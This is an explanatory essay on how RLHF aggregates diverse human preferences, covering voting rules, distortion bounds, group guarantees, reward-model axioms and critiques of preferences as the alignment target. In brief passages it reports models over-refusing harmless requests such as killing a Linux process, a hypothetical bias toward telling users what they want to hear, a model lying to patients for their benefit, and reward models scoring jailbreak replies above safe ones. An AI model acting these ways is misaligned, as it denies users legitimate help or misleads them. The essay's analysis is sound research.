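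Borda count does rank replies by their average value when the differences between people behave like random noise with the same spread for every reply. The opening example doesn't meet this condition, because people disagree much more about A than about B. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### Why the other replies matter

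Borda count averages a reply's win rates against its competitors, so the ranking of two replies can depend on a third. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters see only A and B, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. If developers add C and have raters compare all three pairs equally often, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so B gets the highest score.

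| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

B now comes first, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these rates puts B's score about 0.3 above A's, so the model predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, when only 40% do.

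The ranking also depends on how often C appears. If the replies for comparison come from a language model, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of what the model generates. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, and twenty paraphrases of C would give it much more weight, though their number depends on the sampling and not on anyone's preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates. To use it, a developer first has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as the same answer.

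Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60% who like A best could claim to like B least. B's average would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would win with 0.6. Paid raters who never meet have little reason to coordinate like this, but people who care about a chatbot's politics might do so.

There is a case for B winning despite the reversal, since B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours broad acceptability, so it tends to select a compromise that no group strongly opposes. Critics say it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Some developers collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks replies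 by how many head-to-head contests they win. A would then come first, because it wins both of its contests.

### How much average value a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can get. They assume that each person puts a value between 0 and 1 on every reply, and that a good method should give people a high average value. Distortion measures how far a method can fall short of this:

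$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case of}\;\; \frac{\text{highest average value any policy could achieve}}{\text{average value the method's policy achieves}}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case over every possible population of users, people get half the value they could have had.

They assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes each *person*, where ordinary RLHF uses it to describe everyone at once. Someone who values A at $u(A)$ and B at $u(B)$ chooses A with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u(A)-u(B)))$. The number η measures how reliably people choose what they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, which here already stands for the KL coefficient.)

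This assumption makes a large difference because it lets the data carry some information about intensity. In the opening example, if η is 4.6, a person picks a worthless reply over an ideal one only 1% of the time. The 60% who slightly prefer A choose it in about 71% of their comparisons, while the 40% who strongly prefer B choose A in 1% of theirs. Overall, A wins only 43% of comparisons, so B gets the higher score. If real people with mild preferences choose more consistently than this, comparisons contain less information about intensity and the guarantees get weaker.

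Even under this assumption, some loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to η/2 when η is large. To prove this, the researchers imagine a small minority that values one special reply at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else puts a tiny value on every reply except the special one, which they value at 0. With the right balance between the two groups, every reply wins exactly half its comparisons. The data look like coin flips, so no method can find the special reply, although it has the highest average value.

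Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). DPO trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and in their analysis its results are identical to those of RLHF. NLHF replaces scores with a game in which two policies reply to the same prompt, and a policy wins if people would prefer its reply. Training searches for a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time.

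The game also allows for preferences that form a cycle. Suppose one third of people rank three replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which no set of scores can represent. NLHF's solution gives each reply a third of the time. If one reply beats all the others, and the KL limit allows it, NLHF always gives that one.

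A KL limit caps how far the trained policy can move from the starting model, which has much the same effect as a KL penalty.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | about η/2 | about η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about η, at most of order η² | can grow exponentially with η |

An η of 4.6 gives NLHF a distortion of at most 2.34. Even in the least favourable population, people would get at least 43% of the best achievable average value, which Gölz and colleagues call "quite reasonable". For RLHF without a KL limit, their upper bound is the square of 2.34, about 5.5, so the guarantee falls to 18%. These percentages are worst-case minimums, and a typical population could do much better under either method.

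The exponential result for RLHF comes from a special case. Raters see one popular reply, C, in nearly every comparison, so the data contain almost nothing about how A and B compare. The starting model almost never produces C, and the KL limit stops training from making it common. Training therefore favors A or B based on scores that mostly reflect how each did against C, and it can favor the much worse one. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be when the compared replies come from the starting model, which is closer to ordinary practice. RLHF's distortion has no limit if the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently. This may matter for Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots with the same statistical method and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

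NLHF has a better guarantee, but it doesn't always make the better choice. In the example with A, B and C, it picks A, which beats both B and C, while Borda count picks B. If the 60% who rank A first value it at 1 and B at 0.9, and the other 40% value B at 1 and A at 0, then B has the higher average, 0.94 to 0.60. If the 60% value B at only 0.1, the rankings stay the same, but A has the higher average, 0.60 to 0.46.

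Asking each person for slightly more comparisons would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how different kinds of preference are distributed in a population. A developer could then aim for whatever balance between groups it thought fair. OpenAI already had such data from InstructGPT's rankings, but the loss function treated each ranking as a set of separate comparisons.

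### Guarantees for groups

A high average can hide a badly served minority, and Gölz and colleagues say that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for successful alignment. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to groups. Its method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), gives people different mixtures of replies depending on their groups.

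Groups overlap, since one person can be over 60, a parent and a coffee expert. Running NLHF separately on each combination of groups is impractical, because 20 groups can form up to about a million combinations, most with hardly any data. GLHF instead keeps one mixture of replies for each group. When a user arrives, it blends the mixtures for all the groups they belong to. The user then compares two replies, and GLHF adjusts those mixtures according to the answer. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion bound that NLHF gives the whole population, measured against the best single mixture for that group. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but a very small group still requires a large sample. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite reply and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

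Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and trained on those comparisons. They then used the ratings of people outside the training set to measure how satisfied each of six overlapping groups would be. They repeated the test on six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", using ratings from a language model playing 16 different personas. The table gives the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

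| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the two methods that served everyone the same mixture raised average satisfaction but left the worst-off group further from its own best option than it would have been without training. This is direct evidence that improving an average can hurt a group, although the loss was modest. The simulated raters always chose what they had rated higher, and the theory's guarantees do not cover that case. The advantage remained when the researchers made the raters' choices noisier.

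The experiments involved choosing among a handful of fixed options, so they don't show how GLHF would perform in training a real chatbot. The developer also has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. GLHF gives no separate guarantee to a group the developer doesn't name. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data.

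### Rules that a reward model should satisfy

If fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote, developers could choose the voting rule deliberately. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They want developers to use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups can combine their members' preferences into a decision, when deciding whom to ask, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine the answers.

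Social choice theorists often start from axioms, properties that any acceptable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two of them. Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank one reply above another if everyone prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can express it.

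Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, so a reward model that could score each reply independently would satisfy it too. Ge and colleagues show that a reward model can violate Pareto optimality when its scores depend on shared parameters. They study linear reward models, which multiply each feature of a reply by a weight and add up the results. A real reward model has this form when its developers train only its last layer.

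A simplified version of their proof shows how the failure happens. Suppose a reply has two features, detail and warmth.

| Reply | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Sixty percent of raters like both detail and warmth, but care four times as much about warmth. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Everyone prefers C′ to C, the larger group because it is warmer and the smaller group because it is less detailed. The larger group ranks A above B and B above C, while the smaller group ranks these three replies in reverse.

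The best fit to comparisons among A, B and C puts B's score halfway between the other two. B is also halfway between them in detail, so the reward model can achieve this fit by giving detail a positive weight and warmth a weight of zero. C′ then scores lower than C because it has slightly less detail, even though every rater prefers C′. The comparison between C and C′ can't correct this, because their features are so similar that comparing them barely affects the weights.

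Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with any loss function from a broad family that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, and that these losses can also violate pairwise majority consistency. Penalising the model only for disagreeing with majorities restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, satisfies both. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the reply with the most head-to-head wins among those that a linear reward model could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

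They stress that these results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing methods. Complete agreement among raters is rare, and their proof relies on two nearly identical replies, so the mistake would do little harm. Halpern and colleagues make a better case that the failure matters. Every standard voting rule respects unanimous preferences, so a method that can violate them may also handle weaker agreement badly. They add that later work has extended the failure beyond linear models.

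*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats it as obvious that a final ranking should agree with both unanimous and majority preferences, and examines what must be given up to enforce this. The case for respecting unanimity is very strong, but the case for always following the majority is weaker. In the opening example, the majority prefers A, although B would leave the minority far better off and everyone else hardly worse off. In the example with three replies, majority consistency requires A to come first, so anyone who thinks B is the fairer compromise should reject the axiom.

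*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) applies the same theory to models that developers train on written principles. It treats each principle as a voter that favours whichever of two replies follows the principle better. The paper argues that the linear model and Pareto optimality are more realistic in this setting than in RLHF. With only a few principles, it is quite possible for all of them to favour the same reply.

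### Keeping the disagreement in the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to record disagreement by giving each reply a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another learns a probability for each of several fixed scores. A reply that some people love and others hate gets a wider range than one that everyone finds mediocre.

They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which they combined without giving the reward model labels to distinguish them. For the mean-and-variance model, the replies could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the combined data. The method had therefore detected the conflicting standards in it.

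They then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one. They also tried a cautious setting, in which they judged each reply by the low end of its range of scores.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
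|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution roughly halved the error rate in the best case but lowered agreement on helpfulness by two points. All of the improvement came from caution; without it, both new reward models favoured the harmful reply more often than the ordinary model did, at 30.5% and 32.1%. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these scores, so the results concern only the reward model. They also studied disagreement between two sets of instructions, and disagreement between people may be harder to detect. Caution suits requests for dangerous help, but it would also lower the score of a joke that most people love and a few can't stand.

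Another approach is to protect the worst-off group. Gölz and colleagues describe methods that sort raters into clusters, fit a reward model to each, and train the language model to raise the lowest of these rewards. In the opening example, this would favour B, because A is worthless to 40% of people while B is worth at least 0.8 to everyone. But a developer who has only comparisons can't read those values off the scores, because only the gaps between a group's scores are meaningful. Someone has to decide where zero lies for each group before calling one worse off than another. A group that dislikes every available reply could also control the result.

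*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward models and tries to make them disagree in the same proportions as human raters. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, about 60% of the reward models should score A higher. The method doesn't require identifying the raters or their groups. The researchers fitted sets of eight reward models, starting from an open language model with eight billion parameters, and tested them on new prompts. On every dataset, two to four reward models matched the raters' splits better than any single one could. The models in each set also ranked replies differently from one another. A developer would still have to decide what a chatbot should do when its reward models disagree.

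*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) uses a small simulation to illustrate why separate reward models can help. The simulation had 60 artificial raters, with 20 programmed to prefer concise answers, 20 detailed answers and 20 technical answers. One shared reward model predicted their choices 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Separate models for three clusters of similar preferences raised this to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The researchers didn't train a language model, and because they built the conflict into the raters, the simulation doesn't measure how much real raters conflict.

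### Does the choice of rule matter in practice?

A defender of RLHF can accept all these proofs and still think that a single score usually works. An impossibility result shows that a method fails on some population, which may be very different from the people who use a chatbot. Most of the constructions also require carefully balanced group sizes and values.

Many prompts have an answer that almost everyone would accept as best. For example, people who ask how to remove red wine from wool want the stain gone, whatever their politics or income. If nearly all raters rank the same reply first, Borda count, Copeland's rule and NLHF will normally all choose it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the usual methods have succeeded on tasks where raters largely agree.

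When people disagree, a compromise may be a good answer. Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable, which is a sensible aim for an assistant that must give strangers the same answer. A language model can also write a reply that nobody has compared yet. The college chatbot could mention the Pell Grant in one sentence, which would take richer students a few seconds to read and still help poorer ones. It could also ask whether the student needs financial help. Once the student answers, their situation is part of the prompt and no longer hidden from the reward model.

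This reply is convincing for everyday requests, but it depends on someone noticing where a compromise is needed. The college chatbot's developers would have seen only a high approval rate and a low score for information about grants. To find the prompts that divide people, developers need several people's opinions on each prompt, which InstructGPT's team rarely collected.

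## The objection that preferences are the wrong target

Some critics would reject ratings as a definition of alignment even if raters made no mistakes and developers combined their choices by a rule that everyone accepted. These critics don't think a model should be aligned with preferences. People sometimes prefer things that are bad for them or unfair to others, and a model trained on a perfect record of those preferences would learn to favor the same things.

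*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six targets for alignment. They would differ for a lonely user who writes to a chatbot every evening, "Tell me my friends don't secretly hate me."

| Target | What the chatbot should do | For the lonely user |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she literally asks | State that her friends don't hate her, whether or not it is true |
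| Expressed intentions | What she means by asking | Calm her down and deal with whatever set off tonight's worry |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Give the soothing replies that bring her back each evening |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Perhaps reassure her less, if she would want that on learning that the comfort fades within an hour |
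| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Help her spend time with her friends, even if she would rather stay in and chat |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Also consider honesty, and fairness to friends who can't give their side |

King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, is an old counterexample to literal obedience. Following people's intentions avoids this problem, but people can intend something foolish or cruel. Revealed preferences are practical because developers can observe them, but Gabriel gives three reasons not to rely on them. People choose things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. They also adapt to what they have, so someone used to deprivation may ask for less than they deserve. The lonely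 user, for example, may feel satisfied with a chatbot because she has stopped expecting her friends to call.

Asking what a user would want if she were rational and informed removes some mistakes from her preferences. But developers can only estimate what she would want, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt herself or someone else. A chatbot that served people's interests would be less likely to help with either. Gabriel thinks people disagree fairly little about the core of wellbeing, which includes health, security and relationships. Yet stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. He therefore favours values as the target, in the form of principles that can combine the other targets. One example is John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they wish unless they would harm someone else. This leaves open which principles to use and who should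 choose them.

RLHF doesn't fit neatly into any of Gabriel's six possible targets for alignment. Ouyang and colleagues aimed at users' intentions but recorded the preferences of paid contractors who were following instructions about truth and harm. Gabriel also argues that, with any such method, nobody can work out what a model ought to do just by studying what people choose, because people can be mistaken. Someone first has to decide whose choices should count, as OpenAI did when it screened its contractors.

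### What a preference leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences poorly describe even one person's values. A preference only ranks two options, A and B. It can mean that someone tends to choose A, likes A more, or judges A better all things considered, but it doesn't include the reason. Concepts such as helpfulness and honesty, which philosophers call "thick", carry more information, because calling an action honest both describes it and expresses approval.

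The reasons behind a preference matter because they affect what people would choose in a new situation. Suppose two raters prefer the shorter of two replies to a patient who asks about a diagnosis. One likes it because it is clear, and the other because it leaves out the frightening survival figures. Their comparisons are identical, so nothing in the data predicts that they will disagree if the next patient asks directly for the figures. A developer could fix this particular case by collecting comparisons on the new prompt, but a general assistant constantly receives requests unlike those in its training data.

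Inferring values from choices also requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, called Boltzmann rationality, extends the Bradley–Terry model to any number of options. It makes the probability of choosing an option $c$ proportional to $e^{\eta U(c)}$, where $U(c)$ is the value the person expects from the option and $\eta$ is, as before, their reliability. But $\eta U = (-\eta)(-U)$, so someone with the opposite values who was equally reliable at picking what they valued *least* would make each choice with the same probability. The comparisons fit both descriptions equally well, so we reject the second because of what we already know about people.

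Milder departures from the assumption are more worrying in practice. People's choices depend on how someone frames a question and how much time they have to answer it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling these limits explicitly, so that a choice someone thought about for longer counts as better evidence of their values.

Some options are also hard to rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you would risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone who can't say which is better doesn't necessarily think they are equally good. If they did, a slightly higher income in either country should make them prefer it, but it might not. Giving each option a single score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

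Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision as a process in which a person evaluates the options by each relevant standard, weighs the standards against one another where possible, and then decides. InstructGPT's raters had rules for weighing the standards, but the reward model received only their final rankings. The researchers accept that learning a single reward can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. Advice on removing a wine stain is probably one of these tasks, but advice on whether to leave a marriage probably isn't.

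### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its social role. A tutor that hands over every answer is a bad tutor, even though it may please its students. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on its standards. They envisage many systems with different standards rather than one powerful system aligned with the preferences of humanity as a whole.

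If alignment means matching raters' preferences, a rater who sincerely reports a preference can't be wrong. Defining alignment by the standards of a role would change what a rating means, because a rater can like a reply and still judge that a good tutor wouldn't have given it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods mix up these two judgements.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also reject preferences as the target, but argue that a negotiated standard could be harmful if the people negotiating it have harmful values. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. They regard tolerance of bribery as a rational response to corrupt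 institutions, but worry that a model with the same attitude would help keep those institutions corrupt.

Kazeev and Phan propose a "floor" that no local preference can override. The model should aim to solve the user's actual problem while staying accurate, honest and lawful. For example, it may draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. Above the floor, it should adapt to people's values, such as how much they expect to rely on their families in old age. They argue that each part of the floor can be checked against something other than popularity: accuracy against the facts, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's internal probabilities, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

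This floor excludes less than the examples suggest. Kazeev and Phan themselves count more than 130 jurisdictions where physical punishment of children at home is legal. An accurate model would tell a parent about the evidence of harm, but under the paper's proposal the user's goal also determines which outcome counts as success. A parent who wants immediate obedience might therefore get competent, honest and lawful advice on hitting a child. Ruling this out requires a moral judgement that the child's interests limit the parent's goals, and none of the four checks includes one. Kazeev and Phan say that safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs would remain, but then those limits, and the moral judgements behind them, would be what blocks the advice.

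Their warning about agreement is more convincing, although it applies more to majority votes than to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal. If everyone affected has a say, people who have to pay bribes can object to a standard that tolerates bribery. But children can't easily object, and real negotiations often leave out affected people.

### Conflicts among the three criteria

"Helpful, honest and harmless" is a standard for the role of an assistant, so someone who objects to aligning AI with preferences alone might welcome it. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (*Helpful, harmless, honest?*, 2025) argue that the three criteria are too vague to serve as a standard and conflict with one another. They particularly criticise Bai and colleagues for letting raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, without clear guidelines on acceptable model behaviour.

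Each criterion has its own problems. A comparison shows only which reply is *less* harmful, so raters who see two harmful replies still have to reward one of them. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues make this point about a later Anthropic method in which a model does the comparing, but it also applies to human raters. Comparisons therefore don't set a level at which a reply becomes acceptable. Helpfulness is ambiguous. Developers often take it to mean doing what the user asked without evasion, but questioning the request sometimes helps more. For example, asking the lonely user what happened today might help her more than writing the sentence she asked for.

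Askell and colleagues wanted models to be honest, which included expressing the right amount of uncertainty. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues reply that language models can't introspect, so the words "I'm not sure" reflect only which text is likely to come next. A model could still be calibrated without introspection, because its stated confidence could match how often it is right. But a rater can't judge calibration from a single reply, because checking it requires counting the errors across many answers given with the same confidence.

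The criteria also conflict with one another. A cautious model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program. It may also refuse to write a story about a trans person, which can do harm by suggesting that the subject is shameful. Helpfulness can conflict with honesty too. Chatbots are easier to use when they write like people, but "I'm sorry" implies feelings that, according to Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, current models don't have. Users may then trust a model too much or treat it as a confidant. The warmth that comforts the lonely user could also mislead her about what she is talking to.

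Developers can settle such conflicts with an order of priority, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT's raters. A set order makes ratings more consistent, but doesn't show that the order is right. A programmer and a lonely user may need different orders, which supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case for separate standards.

### What rating one reply omits

Raters usually judge replies to one prompt at a time, but many of a reply's effects come later or fall on other people. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to focus on what a single operator wants, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also consider other people's preferences and wellbeing. Suppose a landlord says a tenant is behind on the rent and asks for a firm letter. A rater can tell whether the letter is clear and firm, but doesn't know whether the tenant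 owes the money or has just lost a job. Developers can instruct raters to consider people outside the conversation, but raters can use only the information in the text.

Other effects build up over months. In an earlier version of their critique, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues distinguish helping once from being consistently helpful. Suppose the lonely user would phone a friend on 20% of evenings without the chatbot's reassurance, and on 15% with it. The reassurance prevents a call on only one evening in twenty, and a rater reading that evening's conversation wouldn't see that it had. Over a year, she makes about 18 fewer calls, which could matter a great deal to a friendship.

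The chatbot may also change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes research on how people and AI systems shape each other over time, including changes in people's self-confidence and the way they communicate. After a year, the lonely user may sincerely prefer the chatbot to her friends, and her ratings would then count in its favour. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preference-based methods tend to treat all changes in preference as equally valid, because they don't represent the details that would justify some changes and not others. They would tend to treat someone who grows to love opera after taking a course the same way as someone who grows to dislike company after months of isolation.

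Some effects appear only across many users. Kazeev and Phan imagine a 1% bias, per conversation, towards telling people what they want to hear, which would affect ten million conversations in a billion. A developer could detect this bias by checking a large enough sample of replies. Sameness is harder to detect, because each reply may be fine on its own. If a million job applicants get similar cover letters, every letter may be excellent, but employers can no longer use them to tell applicants apart. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues similarly worry that widespread use of a few models could spread the phrasing and priorities of the groups that build them.

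Testing a fixed set of replies may not reveal these problems. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) shows that such tests can miss failures when the deployed model produces a different mix of replies from the one tested.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from training alone. They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in software-controlled systems and examines both a system's design and the organisations that run it. For the lonely user's chatbot, this could mean deciding who monitors the effects on heavy users, who can order changes, and how a relative or doctor can report a problem. They also recommend smaller models for limited purposes, because developers can't write adequate safety requirements for software that people might use for anything.

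The case for institutions is strong, because a complaint or a long-term study can reveal effects that no rater sees. But a team that discovered the chatbot was isolating people would still have to decide which replies to reward instead. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues mention a technique that could help, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which people see the simulated consequences of an interaction before they judge it. Its usefulness is limited by the quality of the simulation. Their case against general-purpose models is weaker, because they say little about what users would lose.

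### Judgement, measurement and paternalism

Defenders of ratings can reply that someone has to decide how a standard applies to each case. Razeghi argues that general principles rarely settle this, and cites findings that in a substantial share of preference data, the principles conflict or don't favour either reply. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters to judges, who also have to interpret abstract rules. A developer who adopted role-based standards or Kazeev and Phan's floor would therefore still need people to compare replies, or models that could do it instead.

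This is a good defence of collecting ratings but not of using them to define alignment. Courts need judges, but a judge's verdict doesn't determine whether the defendant committed the crime. A rating can likewise be evidence that a reply is honest without making it honest. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* uses the comparison with judges as a criticism, arguing that current methods give raters too much discretion with too little scrutiny. The defence does show that the two sides are closer in practice than in theory. InstructGPT's raters already applied written standards, so a critic could keep much of the procedure but change the standards and treat the ratings as fallible.

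Measurement is a more serious problem for the critics. A rater can compare two replies in minutes, while changes in a friendship take months to appear and can have many other causes. Gabriel accepts that nobody can observe wellbeing directly, though researchers can collect data on what seems to contribute to it. Values may be even harder to measure. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition is too vague to use. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people about real choices they have made and the criteria behind them.

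Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should measure outcomes because flattery can't change them the way it can sway a rater. They acknowledge a gap between an outcome and its measurement but consider it the smaller problem. The gap could be large for the lonely user. If the developer asks after six months whether the chatbot has improved her life, she may say yes because she has become fond of it.

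Preferences are still the most practical training signal for most everyday requests. This is a reason to use them and to check the results with slower methods, such as follow-up studies, but it doesn't make preferences the goal.

The objection about paternalism is harder to answer. A company that, for people's own good, overrides what they want has to claim that it knows better, and it has commercial interests of its own. The lonely user is an adult who may have good reasons to want comfort tonight. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues themselves warn that deciding, without involving users, what a model should refuse risks paternalism and cultural imposition. Kazeev and Phan add that a model trained on outcomes might learn to lie to people for their benefit, for instance by exaggerating a treatment's chances of success so that patients keep taking it. They therefore treat honesty as a fixed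 limit. The model can choose what to emphasise, as a tactful doctor does, but it can't make things up.

The charge of paternalism is weaker when defenders use it to support RLHF, because raters who follow a company's instructions may also override a user's wishes. The charge also does not apply when a choice would harm someone else. A model that refuses to help a landlord deceive a tenant is protecting the tenant, not acting for the landlord's own good.

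The objection does succeed where a choice mainly affects the person who makes it. Developers need a strong reason to override such a choice, even if they have good evidence about the person's interests. Gabriel's account allows for this because he counts autonomy among the things that make a life go well. The chatbot could comfort the lonely user tonight and ask her at a calmer moment whether she wants it to keep doing that or encourage her to phone someone. Her answer would still be a preference, but about how she wants the chatbot to treat her over time, which raters can't tell from two replies to one message.

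## Is disagreement between raters error or a difference in values?

Suppose five raters judge whether a joke about a religious holiday is harmful, and three say yes. If the other two misjudged it, adding raters and taking a majority vote will usually correct the error. If they sincerely think the joke is harmless, a majority vote overrides their view. And if none of the five had a view before being asked to rate the joke, there is no opinion for a developer to represent.

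Raters may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "harmful" to mean hurtful, and another may take it to mean likely to cause violence. They could have the same values and still give opposite answers. In that case, the developer should rewrite the instructions instead of building a separate model for each rater.

As with InstructGPT's raters, the rate of agreement doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Agreement is often low on subjective tasks. On a scale where 0% is the level expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports 46% for HateXplain, a collection of posts that crowdworkers labelled for hate speech, and 27% for a collection labelled for emotions.

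### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have had no opinion either time. Survey researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change a lot when an "I don't know" option is added.

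People also construct preferences while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that RLHF has the same problem and that researchers should check whether ratings express preferences before arguing about how to combine them. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and that some inconsistency is harmless. For example, someone who picks reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, which a reward model can reasonably learn. They worry more about answers that depend on irrelevant wording, or on nothing at all.

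### Scoring the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts for which the same person had given scores. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

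Both counts include differences that may be sensible. The program matched PRISM pairs by prompt, but people were scoring replies, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the others, the rater may have liked one reply better. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" were cases in which a rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

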